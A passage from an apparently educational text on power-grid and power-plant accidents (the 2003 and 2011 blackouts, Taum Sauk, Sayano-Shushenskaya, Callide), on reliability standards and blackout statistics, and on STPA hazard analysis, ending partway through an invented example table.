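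Other people could see parts of what was happening, and many phoned. American Electric Power, a neighbouring utility, called at 14:32 because the Star–South Canton line had briefly tripped and reconnected five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's alarms had frozen, so its operators had no alarm for this, and they did not pursue it. The neighbour called again at 15:19 with confirmation from a relay at its end of the line. The FirstEnergy operator answered that there was no alarm and therefore no problem, and the neighbour's staff then dismissed their own correct recording as a "fluke".

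The calls became more urgent after 15:35. The Perry nuclear plant reported voltage spikes three times and warned that it might soon disconnect. A tree-trimming crew saw the Hanna–Juniper line touch a tree but reported the wrong line. The operators could see power flowing on the line the crew named, so the report seemed false. At 15:42 an operator finally told the computer staff that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers". Yet when a neighbouring coordinator called at 15:56 about an overload on FirstEnergy's own Sammis–Star line, the operators still thought the trouble was on American Electric Power's side.

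The first dismissals of the calls are understandable, because a screen fed directly by substations is usually more reliable than a caller with partial information. The later ones are harder to excuse. The Task Force attributed much of the failure to how the control room worked. Each person had one or two clues, and nobody put them together. The operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from those who handled transmission, they kept separate handwritten logs, and the room had no wall map of the grid.

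FirstEnergy's staff also had little practice handling emergencies and few quick ways to act. The investigators calculated that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:06 would have prevented the wider blackout, though they wrote that by 15:46 it might already have been too late. The company had no automatic scheme to do this, and its operators could disconnect few customers remotely and had to send people out to disconnect the rest. Working alarms would have given the operators a chance to prevent the blackout but would not have guaranteed that they could.

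### The relays that spread the cascade

As the large lines dropped out, their power moved to the lower-voltage 138 kV network. Sixteen 138 kV lines eventually failed, cutting off about 600 MW of customer demand in and around Akron. At 16:05:57 the Sammis–Star line tripped, after which the operators could no longer stop the cascade. A protection relay had disconnected the line, which had not touched a tree, because heavy load produced much the same readings as a distant short circuit.

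The relay was of a common type that divides voltage by current to get the apparent impedance of the line:

Z = V / I

A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so Z falls, and it falls further the nearer the fault is. Engineers set such a relay to cover three zones. Zone 1 is the nearest 80% of the line, and the relay trips at once for faults there. Zone 2 covers the rest of the line and just beyond, and the relay trips after a slight delay. Zone 3 reaches much further, as a backup in case equipment elsewhere fails to clear a fault, and the relay waits a second or two before it trips. To reach that far, zone 3 has to include higher values of Z, which are closer to those of a heavily loaded line.

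Sammis–Star was carrying about 120% of its rated current, and the voltage at one end had fallen to 90.8% of normal. The relay therefore measured an apparent impedance about three-quarters of the value at rated current and normal voltage (0.908 / 1.2 = 0.76). A large rise in reactive power also moved the measurement towards the relay's tripping zone. The relay tripped the line in accordance with its setting, although there was no fault on the line.

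Thirteen more important lines tripped in the same way over the next five minutes. Some of the relays were in Michigan, where engineers had set zone 2 to reach as far as zone 3 and to trip without deliberate delay. The Task Force concluded that these settings greatly enlarged the blackout but did not cause it. If the overloaded lines had stayed connected, they might have lasted another 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into something. One 138 kV line survived for about 20 minutes at 160 to 180% of its normal rating. In that time, someone might have recognised the emergency and cut load.

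By 16:10:38, the usual transmission routes into Detroit and Cleveland from the south and west were out of service. Power surged toward the two cities around the other side of Lake Erie, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from about 300 MW to 3,700 MW, and relays along the route also responded to the surge as if it were a fault. Overloads and power swings drove this cascade, whereas rising voltage drove the one in Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

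By 16:13 at least 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The blackout affected about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of load. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost to the country range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

More automation might have limited the damage. According to the Task Force's modelling, equipment that automatically cut off customers when voltage fell too low could have stopped the overloads from spreading out of northern Ohio at about 16:09. Some other regions already had such equipment.

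### How a remedial action scheme works

Engineers design a remedial action scheme by simulating a specific event, such as the loss of a large line, to find what would overload next. They then choose a quick remedy, such as disconnecting a generator, and write it into the scheme's logic. Once the scheme is in service, instruments measure flows and breaker positions. If these meet the conditions in the logic, a signal opens the chosen breakers, often within a fraction of a second.

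Such a scheme lets a grid operator run existing lines closer to their limits and rely on the scheme if a line fails. The N-1 rule would otherwise require lower flows at all times in case of that failure. The scheme is much cheaper than building another line, but it makes the grid depend on logic that may go for years without operating.

Two schemes in southern California were central to the 2011 blackout. One protected equipment around the S Line, a 230 kV link between San Diego's utility and the Imperial Irrigation District, a utility in the desert to the east. The scheme disconnected generators at La Rosita in Mexico if more than 269 MW flowed from the San Diego side into Imperial, and disconnected the S Line itself if the flow exceeded 289 MW.

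The other scheme, which had never operated before, was at the San Onofre nuclear plant, where five 230 kV lines ran south to San Diego. If their combined current stayed above 8,000 amps, the scheme opened the connection between San Diego and the network to the north. Its owner, Southern California Edison, classed the scheme as a "safety net", a last defence against extreme events, and believed this exempted it from study.

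### Eleven minutes in September 2011

Power reached San Diego along three parallel routes: a 500 kV line from Arizona to the east, the San Onofre lines from the north, and a weaker network across the Imperial district between them. At 15:27:39 on 8 September 2011, a technician was isolating equipment at a substation in Arizona. Distracted by a conversation about the next stage of the job, the technician had written a completion time on the wrong line of the instructions and skipped two steps. A switch opened under load, an arc formed, and the protection correctly disconnected the 500 kV line in 43 milliseconds.

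N-1 requires a grid to withstand a single failure like this one, and the same line had tripped two months earlier without causing a cascade. This time the line's 1,391 MW moved to the other two routes. FERC and NERC (2012) reconstructed the minutes that followed from recorders that took 30 readings a second.

| Time | Event | Current on the San Onofre lines afterwards (scheme limit: 8,000 amps) |
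|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | The 500 kV line from Arizona trips | 5,900 |
| 15:27:49 | A generator in Mexico trips | 6,200 |
| 15:28:16 | Two overloaded transformers in Coachella Valley trip | 6,600 |
| 15:32:10 | The Ramon transformer trips, and 444 MW of Imperial's load follows | Peaks near 7,800, settles at 7,200 |
| 15:35:40 | Two transformers near Yuma, Arizona, trip | 7,400 |
| 15:36:40 to 15:37:41 | More transformers and a Yuma power plant trip | 7,800 |
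| 15:37:55 | A 161 kV line trips, leaving southern Imperial dependent on the S Line | 8,400 |
| 15:37:58 | The S Line scheme disconnects 432 MW of generation in Mexico | 9,500 |
| 15:38:02 | The S Line scheme disconnects the S Line | 8,700 |
| 15:38:21 | The San Onofre scheme separates San Diego from the north | None |

The Coachella Valley transformers tripped first because Imperial had set their relays to trip at 127% of normal load, and the loss of the Arizona line pushed them to 130%. Their emergency rating was 110%, so operators had very little margin between that rating and the trip point. Imperial's contingency analysis had shown 44 minutes earlier that losing one of these transformers would overload the other past its trip point. The operator did not have that display open, and the warning made no sound.

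The Ramon transformer lasted four minutes longer only because Imperial had mistakenly set its relay at 207% instead of the intended 120%. At 120%, it would have tripped almost immediately. Imperial corrected the setting after the blackout, and FERC and NERC criticised the correction for raising the risk of another cascade.

When the S Line scheme then detected a high flow into Imperial, it disconnected generators that were also helping to supply San Diego. San Diego had to draw the missing power from the north, over lines already above their limit. The transformer the scheme was meant to protect was carrying only 38% of its normal load at the time. The scheme had originally protected a different transformer, which was then the only link between the 230 kV line and Imperial's lower-voltage network. Imperial later added a second link, but no one reviewed whether the scheme was still necessary.

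In the FERC and NERC simulation, if the scheme had disconnected only the S Line and left the generators running, the current at San Onofre would have settled at about 7,730 amps. Imperial would still have lost power, but San Diego would probably have kept it. In reality, the current stayed above 8,000 amps for 26 seconds, and the San Onofre scheme operated. In another simulation, without the San Onofre scheme, San Diego kept power with only minor overloads nearby.

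San Diego, the Yuma area and northern Baja California were now an island with far too little generation. Within roughly a second, relays cut off customers using about 3,800 MW to save it. In Baja California they cut 512 MW of demand, but generators supplying about 590 MW also tripped, so the shortfall there grew. Frequency briefly levelled out at 57.2 Hz. Most generators on the island would have stayed connected down to 57 Hz, but engineers had set one San Diego plant to trip at 57.3 Hz. When it tripped, the island lost another 520 MW, frequency fell again and the remaining generators tripped too.

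Seventeen seconds after the separation, the whole island had lost power. The San Onofre reactors also shut down, although they were still connected to the healthy grid to the north. They shut down because the separation had made their turbines speed up, which the turbine controls treated as a fault.

About 2.7 million customers (each one an electricity meter) lost power, some for 12 hours, and the affected utilities lost roughly 7,800 MW of load. FERC (2015) put the number of people without power at more than 5 million.

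### What the control rooms could see in 2011

The California Independent System Operator had better displays than the operators in Ohio, but it had no display or alarm for the separation scheme's limit of 8,000 amps, or about 3,100 MW, and nobody was monitoring it. When its operators saw that the San Onofre lines had exceeded their 2,500 MW limit, they began starting small power plants in San Diego. They believed they had the usual 30 minutes, and one of the plants they called on needed 20 minutes to start.

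San Diego's utility estimated that it could have cut off 240 MW of customers within two and a half minutes, but no one asked it to. By the scheme's conversion, that is about 620 amps, which would have lowered the final current from 8,700 amps to just under 8,100. The cut might not have been quite enough without help from generators or another utility.

Arizona Public Service, which ran the failed line, told the other control rooms that the line would be back within minutes. This was not possible because the alternating voltages at its two ends had drifted about 72 degrees out of step, and a safety relay blocked reconnection above 60. The company had no instrument that could measure the difference while the line was dead. The regional coordinator gave no orders during the eleven minutes, partly because it expected the line to return, so a confident but mistaken phone call again delayed the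 response.

The alarm failure in Ohio was mostly a display problem, while the 2011 schemes acted quickly on unfamiliar rules. Although every rule involved could be written in a sentence, a transformer relay in one utility's desert network helped trigger a separation scheme at another company's nuclear plant, a good example of Perrow's interactive complexity.

### Why engineers cannot test every combination

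Suppose that a region has 20 remedial action schemes. The number of pairs that could interfere with each other is

20 × 19 / 2 = 190

which a planning department could study. But more than two schemes may operate in the same disturbance. If each one either operates or does not, the number of combinations is

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

Twenty schemes, each of which may or may not operate, have 1,048,576 possible combinations. At one minute per simulation, a computer would need about two years to test them all, and each added scheme doubles the total. This count leaves out the order in which the schemes act. There are 15,504 ways to choose five schemes out of 20, and any five can operate in 120 different orders, which makes 1,860,480 sequences for groups of five alone.

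The result also depends on the state of the grid. The two California schemes interfered only because a major line and several transformers were already out on a hot afternoon. Testing 190 pairs against 800 possible failures, about the number of failures the Ohio investigators simulated, would take 152,000 runs. Those runs would cover only one level of demand and one set of running generators.

Most of the combinations are harmless or physically impossible, and engineers can rule out many by considering which schemes share lines. The number of combinations also doesn't excuse what happened in 2011, because the damaging interaction was between two schemes and so would have been one of the 190 pairs. Nobody had found it because nobody had studied how the San Onofre scheme affected the wider grid. A basic study would have revealed a worse problem. According to FERC and NERC, if the scheme had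 operated by accident on an otherwise normal day, it could have blacked out San Diego whenever the city's demand was above 3,500 MW. In 2010, demand was above that level for 851 hours, about a tenth of the year.

Testing can therefore catch the simple interactions, which may be the most common, but it cannot show that no harmful combination remains. Engineers can reduce the number of combinations by removing schemes they no longer need. They can also leave more margin between normal operation and the point at which a scheme acts.

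### What the rules now require

In 2003 American reliability rules were voluntary. The Task Force's main recommendation was to make them compulsory and penalize violations. Congress did so in 2005, and the first compulsory NERC standards took effect in 2007, so the 2011 blackout happened under compulsory rules. FERC closed its investigation of the 2011 blackout with six settlements. The last required the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), the regional coordinator in 2011, to pay $16 million.

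The rule that most directly addresses the Ohio alarm failure came much later. Since April 2018, NERC's standard TOP-010 has required transmission operators to have a separate monitor that notifies the staff on shift when the alarm processor fails. A companion standard, IRO-018, requires the same of regional coordinators. Both standards also require procedures for judging the quality of real-time data and of the analysis based on it, so operators should know when a state estimator's result is unreliable. The half-hourly reliability assessment described earlier became compulsory in 2017. Together, these rules would have addressed the frozen alarms and MISO's forgotten timer.

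Another standard, PRC-023, covers relays that trip on load. On most lines, they must be set to allow at least 150% of the line's highest emergency rating, even when voltage falls to 85% of normal. FERC and NERC recommended similar margins for transformers like those in Coachella Valley, which were outside the standard because part of their network ran at 92 kV. Regulators had treated equipment below 100 kV as local, although in 2011 about 12% of the lost line's power flowed through such equipment.

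The joint inquiry made 27 recommendations, and WECC's *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response* also mentions eight broader concerns that NERC's president raised that July. Several recommendations dealt with remedial action schemes. Within a month of the blackout, WECC had already widened its definition of these schemes to include safety nets.

NERC's national standard on these schemes, PRC-012-2, took effect in January 2021. Before an owner puts a new or altered scheme into service, the regional coordinator must review it and the owner must resolve any problems found. Planners must re-examine every scheme at least every five years, including for harmful interactions with other schemes and protection systems. Owners must analyse each operation or failure to operate, usually within 120 days. They must also test most schemes every six years, and those with limited impact every twelve.

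These reviews would very probably have exposed the conflict between the S Line and San Onofre schemes. The standard does not specify how many combinations a planner must examine, and examining all of them would be impractical. Five years is also a long time between reviews on a grid where new plants and lines change the flows every year.

### How often large blackouts happen

Investigations can explain individual blackouts, but they cannot show whether blackouts of this size are freak events or a regular feature of large grids. Benjamin Carreras, David Newman, Ian Dobson and Bruce Poole examined this in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (2004). They used NERC's records of 427 North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998, about one every 13 days. They had up to three measures of each blackout's size: power lost, energy not delivered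 and customers affected. They plotted how often blackouts of each size occurred.

The frequency of large blackouts fell off slowly, roughly as a power law:

p(x) ∝ x^(−α)

where x is the size and p(x) its probability density. The exponent α was between about 1 and 2, depending on the measure. The chance of a blackout larger than x then falls as x^(1−α), so one ten times as large is at most ten times as rare. In an exponential distribution with an average of 1,000 MW, by contrast, blackouts above 10,000 MW would be about 8,000 times rarer than those above 1,000 MW. Statisticians say that a distribution has a heavy tail when extreme values are this common.

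If damage grows in proportion to size, a heavy tail like this means the few largest blackouts together cause at least as much harm as the many small ones. A planner would therefore be seriously wrong to treat a blackout like the one in 2003 as too unlikely to matter.

The heavy tail is well supported, but its exact shape is less certain. *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2009), by Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman, re-examined 211 blackouts from 1984 to 2002 with a stricter statistical method. It measured blackouts by customers affected and estimated α at 2.3, with an uncertainty of 0.3. A power law was plausible, but only 59 blackouts were large enough to be in the tail, and the data could not rule out other curves, such as a log-normal distribution. If α is 2.3, a blackout ten times as large is about 20 times as rare, which is still far more common than the exponential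 curve would suggest.

Researchers disagree more about the cause. Carreras and colleagues favour self-organised criticality, which physicists illustrate with a sandpile. As grains drop onto the pile one by one, its sides steepen until a single grain can start an avalanche of any size. In their account, rising demand steadily uses up a grid's spare capacity, and engineers add capacity mainly after blackouts. Together these keep the grid near the point where a small failure can spread widely. They found moderate long-term memory in the blackout record, much like that of a simulated sandpile. Their grid model, in which demand grows and utilities strengthen the lines involved in each blackout, also produced a heavy tail.

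This evidence fits the theory, but it also fits other explanations. In 1999, Jean Carlson and John Doyle proposed highly optimised tolerance, a mechanism in which engineers protect a system efficiently against the disturbances they expect but leave it fragile against rare ones. This can also generate a power law. Tommaso Nesti, Fiona Sloothaak and Bert Zwart offered a simpler explanation in *Emergence of Scale-Free Blackout Sizes in Power Grids* (2020). Blackout sizes may have a heavy tail because city sizes do, with many small towns and a few huge cities. They supported this with mathematics and with simulations that included the German transmission grid.

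Which explanation is right affects what a grid operator should do. In the model built by Carreras and colleagues, some measures that prevented small blackouts made large ones more frequent, because demand grew to use the spare capacity and the grid again ran near its limits. If city sizes explain the tail, there is no particular reason to expect that trade-off. The historical record has not settled the question. Paul Hines, Jay Apt and Sarosh Talukdar, in *Large Blackouts in North America* (2009), found no decline in the frequency of large blackouts between 1984 and 2006, but their data ended just before the reliability standards became compulsory.

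## Accidents under automatic control inside power plants

Serious accidents have happened inside power plants, even though hidden rules should be less of a problem there. A plant usually has a single owner that can look up any setting, whereas San Diego lost power in 2011 partly because of settings that belonged to other companies. In Missouri in 2005, Siberia in 2009 and Queensland in 2021, automatic equipment with fixed logic either worked from wrong or incomplete information or lost its power supply, and the backup failed too. In each case, people at the plant had known about a relevant fault for weeks or months without fixing it, so it is debatable how much the automation mattered.

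### The reservoir at Taum Sauk

Taum Sauk is a pumped-storage plant about 90 miles southwest of St. Louis. Two machines pump water up to a reservoir on a flattened mountaintop when demand is low, and the water runs back down through them when demand is high, generating up to 450 MW. No river feeds the upper reservoir, and its designers gave it no spillway, so it would overflow unless the pumps stopped in time. Operators ran the plant remotely from a control room at Bagnell Dam, on instructions from St. Louis.

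In 2004 the owner, AmerenUE, lined the leaking reservoir with a plastic membrane and replaced the level instruments. The new pressure sensors hung in a pipe, at an elevation of 1,500 feet. The controller worked out the water level from

level = 1,500 + p / (ρg)

where p is the measured pressure and ρg is the weight of a unit volume of water, so that p / (ρg) is the depth of water above the sensor. This is correct only while the sensor stays at 1,500 feet. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, the report of an independent panel that FERC appointed, explain that the installers did not bolt the pipe to the concrete, because the bolts would have pierced the new liner. They tied it to two steel cables instead. The fastenings gave way, currents from the pumps bent the pipe sideways, and the bending drew the sensors upwards. A sensor that is four feet too high gives a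 level that is four feet too low.

AmerenUE had good warning of this. On 25 September 2005, wind drove waves over the wall. Two days later, when the controls showed a water level of 1,596 feet, two employees climbed on top of their vehicle and found the water within four inches of the top of the wall. Staff dropped one of the three sensors from the average and added 0.4 feet to the reading. In early October they found the pipe bowed and lowered the automatic shut-off for the last pump by two feet, to 1,594. They planned to fix the mounting in the spring. The lower shut-off allowed for the error as they understood it in October, but the pipe kept moving.

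On the night of 13 December, with both pumps running, the indicated level fell by a foot and a half in one minute. Over the 20 minutes starting just before that drop, it rose about one foot when it should have risen about three. *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), by FERC's own investigators, notes that the system stored these readings but had no alarm for an implausible rate of rise. The operators had graphs of the level, yet all but one of those the panel interviewed said they had never seen anything unusual on them.

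One pump stopped automatically at 04:39. The operator stopped the other by hand at 05:15, as instructed, when the display showed a water level of 1,593.7 feet. At that level the stop would have been in good time, but the water was actually at about 1,597.7 feet and already pouring over the wall. The dam broke, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes. According to the Southeast Missourian's *Report says rebuilding reservoir a viable option*, the flood swept a park superintendent, his wife and their three children out of their home and injured them, but killed nobody.

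AmerenUE also had a backup that used two probes near the top of the reservoir instead of pressure sensors. The probes completed an electric circuit when water touched them, and at first either one could stop the pumps. After some false trips, apparently caused by waves, staff changed the program so that a probe had to stay wet for 60 seconds, and then so that both had to be wet. They also raised the probes.

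| Elevation (feet) | What was there |
|---|---|
| 1,597.7 | Upper probe on the night of the accident, and roughly the highest water level |
| 1,597.4 | Lower probe on the night of the accident |
| 1,597.0 | Lowest point of the wall |
| 1,596.2 and 1,596.0 | The two probes as first installed |
| 1,594.0 | Indicated level at which the last pump would stop automatically |
| 1,593.7 | Indicated level when the operator stopped it |

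Requiring both probes weakens a backup more than one might guess. Suppose each probe independently fails to respond with probability p. If either can stop the pumps, the backup fails only when both probes fail, with probability p². If both must respond, it fails when either one does:

1 − (1 − p)² ≈ 2p

For p = 1%, the chance of failure rises about 200-fold, from 0.01% to about 2%. By the same arithmetic, false trips become much rarer, which is presumably why people who were tired of them liked the change.

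Both probes worked when engineers tested them afterwards, but the upper one was too high to get wet for long enough, if at all. The lower one probably did get wet, and FERC calculated that if it could have stopped the pump alone, after a ten-second delay, the water would have peaked 3.6 inches lower. That might have saved the dam, because Hendron and colleagues put the wall at 1,597.4 to 1,597.5 feet where it broke. But with the probes at their original heights, even the weakened logic would have stopped the pump at about 1,596.3 feet, safely below the wall, so the height of the probes mattered more than the program. Whoever raised them seems not to have known that the wall had settled unevenly and that 33 of its panels were lower than the upper probe.

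AmerenUE had no formal procedure for changing the control program, and whoever made a change decided how much to test it. In one change, someone mistyped the name of a signal, which disconnected the probes from one of the two pumps. That pump was already off on the night of the accident, so the error made no difference.

The panel blamed the loose sensors, the misplaced probes, the near absence of visual checks and the decision to fill the reservoir to within a foot of the top. That left little margin, because by FERC's figures even a firmly mounted sensor could be wrong by 0.58 feet. The panel also called the missing spillway "a most important root cause". This seems its most useful finding, because a spillway big enough for both pumps would have worked regardless of the sensor readings or any changes to the program. The panel expected FERC to apply these conclusions to other pumped-storage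 plants without spillways.

### The turbine at Sayano-Shushenskaya

On 17 August 2009 a turbine at Sayano-Shushenskaya, Russia's largest hydroelectric plant, broke loose and killed 75 workers. A fire that night had disabled the Bratskaya plant, which normally varied its output to keep frequency steady in the same area, so the grid dispatcher gave this job to Sayano-Shushenskaya. According to Hydrolink (2020), a magazine for hydraulic engineers, the plant was unsuited to the job because it usually ran at steady output and the area's smelters could change their demand very suddenly.

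The plant had recently fitted Unit 2 with a new governor and a joint load controller, a program that divides the plant's required output among the turbines. The trade publication NS Energy reports that the plant's total output swung between 2,800 and 4,400 MW overnight and that Unit 2's output changed the most because it was the lead unit.

Large turbines of this kind run smoothly near full output but vibrate at some lower outputs, where the water leaving the wheel swirls and surges. Operators are supposed to cross that range quickly and as seldom as they can. Given the 1,600 MW swings in the plant's output, the controller very probably took Unit 2 through that range several times. A load controller uses electrical output, so unless engineers also connect it to vibration readings, it will send a worn turbine through the rough range just as it would a sound one.

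At 08:13 Unit 2 suddenly lost its entire load. According to Nikolai Kutin, head of the safety regulator Rostekhnadzor, a 1,500-ton part of the unit snapped its restraining bolts and flew 14 metres into the air, and flooding and short circuits then crippled the plant (Gutterman, 2009, *Negligence a Factor in Russian Power Plant Accident That Killed 75*).

Staff at Sayano-Shushenskaya could have known that the unit was in poor condition. The Investigative Committee of Russia brought criminal charges against members of the plant's equipment-monitoring service, alleging that they had let the unit run with excessive vibration for a long time and had not corrected it during repairs early that year. On the day of the accident, vibration at the turbine bearing reached 840 microns, against a limit of 160. Kutin also faulted the automatic equipment. Interfax's *Watchdog to sum up results of Sayano-Shushenskaya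 HPP disaster inquiry Sept 17* reports that he said safety mechanisms had failed to activate and that Unit 2 had no backup power, which he saw no reason for.

Rostekhnadzor's final report attributed the accident to heavy vibration combined with lax maintenance and inspection. The magazine POWER quoted Kutin as telling reporters that the report named so many managers and officials because the technical causes had been "in the making for a long time".

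The regulator's emphasis looks right. Metal fatigue builds up over many cycles of stress, and sound bolts should have survived one night of rough running. The load controller added cycles and put the largest swings on a unit that was already shaking too much. It may well have determined when the bolts broke, but it is much harder to argue that they would have held without it. The worse gap in the automation was that no protective device shut the turbine down when its vibration passed the limit.

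### The generator at Callide that stayed connected

Power plants run their protection relays, much of their control equipment and some emergency pumps on direct current (DC) from batteries and chargers, so that these keep working when the ordinary supply fails. The circuit breaker that disconnects a generator normally needs DC power to open, so it stays closed if it loses that supply. This differs from a reactor whose control rods are held up by electromagnets, where a loss of power makes the rods fall and stops the reaction.

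On 25 May 2021, the DC system voltage collapsed at Callide C4, a 420 MW coal-fired unit in Queensland, just as staff were connecting a new battery charger, according to Argus Media's *Australian coal plant blast cause 'complex'* (2024). The turbine tripped, which cut off its steam, but the generator stayed connected to the grid. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the grid in eastern Australia, said that at 13:34 the unit "stopped generating but did not disconnect from the power system" (quoted in WattClarity's *AEMO releases Preliminary Report*, 2021).

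A generator in that condition becomes a motor, drawing power from the grid to keep its shaft turning. Relays are meant to detect this and open the breaker, but at Callide they had lost their power supply. For the same reason, the operators could not monitor the unit, so neither they nor the automatic equipment could respond.

The machine ran like this for about half an hour. According to the Australian Energy Regulator (AER), it failed catastrophically at around 2 p.m., several important transmission lines near Callide tripped, and four power stations went offline or had to cut their output severely. Queensland lost about 3,045 MW of generation and 2,300 MW of customer load. AEMO's *Preliminary Report* (2021) adds that the state's grid was temporarily separated from the New South Wales grid.

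The DC supply also had a backup, an automatic switch that should have connected C4 to the station's standby DC system. ESD News' *Callide C4 incident "could not have been anticipated"* reports that the switch had been out of action since an accident in January damaged it. CS Energy, the state-controlled company that operates the plant, had worked out a modification but not yet installed it. Staff could still have operated the switch by hand, but they would have had to identify what had failed without most of their usual instruments.

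In February 2024 CS Energy called the accident a "complex series of events that could not have been anticipated", which is close to Perrow's idea of a system accident. The engineering firm Brady Heywood, whose inquiry CS Energy commissioned and published, was more critical of the company. Its main organisational finding, according to ESD News' *Forensic report blames CS Energy for Callide C explosion*, was that CS Energy had failed to put effective process safety practices in place. Such practices would have made the company more likely to spot and manage the risks of replacing the charger.

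Brady Heywood's view is more convincing. The company knew that the automatic switch was broken, and it could easily have asked what would happen if the DC supply failed while a new charger was going into service, even if perhaps nobody could have predicted how the charger would behave. The regulator took the company that traded the plant's power to court for failing to meet its performance standards, and WattClarity reports a penalty of 9 million Australian dollars in February 2025.

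### How much the control logic mattered

One could argue that automation was irrelevant to these accidents, because any machine will eventually fail if people mistreat it. AmerenUE postponed a repair, the staff in Siberia tolerated a shaking turbine, and CS Energy did risky work with a broken switch.

A fair test of that view keeps the poor maintenance and changes only the control design. At Taum Sauk, an alarm comparing the rise in water level with the amount pumped could have gone off at about 23:20, nearly six hours before the dam broke. The plant also had a second pressure gauge, on the pipe leading down to the turbines. On the morning before the accident, with the reservoir just filled, it read 4.2 feet higher than the reservoir sensors. The gauge was unreliable while water was moving, but comparing the two readings whenever the pumps were idle would have exposed the error.

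At Callide, a separate DC supply for the breaker and its relays would probably have allowed the breaker to disconnect the generator, even with the charger and switch unchanged. This is more about wiring than algorithms, but the wiring is part of how the designers arranged the automatic protection. At Sayano-Shushenskaya, gentler load sharing might only have postponed the accident. An automatic trip on high vibration would have done more to prevent it, if the staff had left it on.

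Bad maintenance explains why something broke in each plant, but one fault got past every defence at Taum Sauk and Callide because the backups were not independent. At Taum Sauk, the pressure sensors and the probes worked on different principles, but the same organisation set both without knowing how high its own wall was. At Callide, the relays, the breaker and the operators' displays all needed the same DC supply. These are common-cause failures, and counting the backups on a drawing would not have revealed them.

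Management decisions and control logic also overlap. The staff at Taum Sauk made a management decision in code when they required both probes to be wet for a minute. The change removed a regular nuisance but weakened a defence they had not yet needed. Anyone who runs a plant with oversensitive alarms will be tempted to make a similar change.

A similar weakness appeared in Callide's neighbouring unit, C3, four years after the explosion. CS Energy's *Callide Power Station Unit C3 Incident Report* (2025) describes how a large lump of hardened ash fell inside the boiler on 4 April 2025 and disturbed the flame. The unit tripped late, the fuel reignited, and the resulting pressure surge damaged the boiler and put it out of service for about two months. The logic that read the flame sensors had built-in time delays, which the company has since removed, according to its *Callide Power Station* page.

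## Hazard analysis for systems made of many controllers

Engineers have formal methods for finding weaknesses like those at Taum Sauk and Callide before they cause an accident. Older methods cover parts that can break, while System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also covers commands that would be dangerous even if nothing had broken. STPA suits a grid because thousands of automatic devices act on the same voltage and frequency.

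### What the older methods assume

Failure modes and effects analysis works from the bottom up. Engineers list every component, write down each way it could fail, and work out what that failure would do to the system. Fault tree analysis works from the top down. Engineers start with an outcome, such as a pump stopping, and trace its causes back to individual parts, joining them with AND and OR. For a pump with one motor and two power supplies, A and B:

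pump stops = motor fails OR (A fails AND B fails)

If the motor fails once in 10,000 demands and each supply once in 1,000, the pump fails with a probability of about 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000101, so the motor is the part to improve.

Fault trees are good at finding combinations of faults. *Assessment of Hazard Analysis Methods for Nuclear Power Cyber Security*, by Turner, Wheeler and colleagues, describes a tree for a plant's circulating-water system that revealed eight pairs of digital faults. Any one pair could disable the system without a hardware failure or human error. Failure modes and effects analysis misses such combinations because it considers failures one at a time, and it also ignores timing.

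Both methods assume that an accident starts with a failure. But in 2011 the S Line scheme disconnected generators exactly as its rules required. When a device does what its designers specified, the analyst has no failure mode to enter in a table. An analyst can still write "software gives the wrong command" at the bottom of a fault tree, but the tree does little to show when a command would be wrong.

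Thomas, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who developed STPA with Nancy Leveson, gives an example from aviation (2018). In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway in a crosswind, touching down on one side first. Its software used wheel speed and the weight on each main landing-gear strut, which had to reach 6.3 tons, to detect whether the aircraft was on the ground. Because one side carried too little weight and the wheels were sliding on water, the software blocked reverse thrust for nine seconds, and the aircraft used up more than half the runway. Two people died. The software had worked as designed, and Airbus later lowered the threshold to 2 tons.

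### Safety as a control problem

Leveson proposed a different model of accidents in 2004 and developed it in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). In this model, accidents happen when the controls on a system do not keep it within safe limits. A broken part can cause this, but so can a badly chosen rule or a missing measurement.

The basic unit is a control loop, in which a controller (a relay, a program or a person) sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The commands depend on a set of rules and on the controller's process model, which is its representation of the process. According to *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2018), this model includes the current state of the process, the ways that state can change, and how the variables should relate to one another. A person's process model is a set of beliefs, and a simple relay's may be a single number.

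If the process model is wrong, even good rules produce bad commands. The program at Taum Sauk still treated its sensors as being at 1,500 feet after they had moved. MISO's state estimator modeled a dead line as in service, and the operators at Three Mile Island believed the reactor had too much water. In these cases the controllers needed better feedback, and more reliable pumps or computers would not have helped.

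Leveson applies the same idea to managers and regulators, who control how engineers design and maintain equipment. This breadth makes the model hard to refute, because an investigator can describe almost any accident as inadequate control. Perrow's theory has a similar problem. Leveson's model is easier to defend as the basis for a practical method, since engineers can check whether the method finds hazards.

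### The four steps of STPA

The method's manual is the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018). The steps, which Thomas (2024) also sets out in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, are:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis, by naming the losses to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous system states, that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, with every controller, its commands and its feedback.
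3. Identify unsafe control actions, the commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances.
4. Identify loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about.

For the third step, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2024) lists four ways a control action can be unsafe. The controller may fail to give a command that safety requires, or give an unsafe one. It may give a potentially safe command too early or too late. Or it may stop the action too soon or continue it too long.

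### An invented example: voltage control with an override

Suppose a grid operator must keep its network's voltage between 380 and 420 kV. A program reads the voltage at ten substations and switches shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power and so lower the voltage. Its staff can override the program by locking a coil in or out of service.

The losses to prevent are blackouts and damaged equipment, and the hazard is a voltage outside the permitted range. In the control structure, the operator controls the program, which controls the coil switches. Although nearby power stations belong to other companies, the analysts include their relays because these disconnect the stations at 440 kV. They then consider the command to connect a coil and the operator's ability to override it.

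| Type of unsafe action | Program | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Does not connect a coil when voltage is too high | Does not override a program that is using frozen readings |
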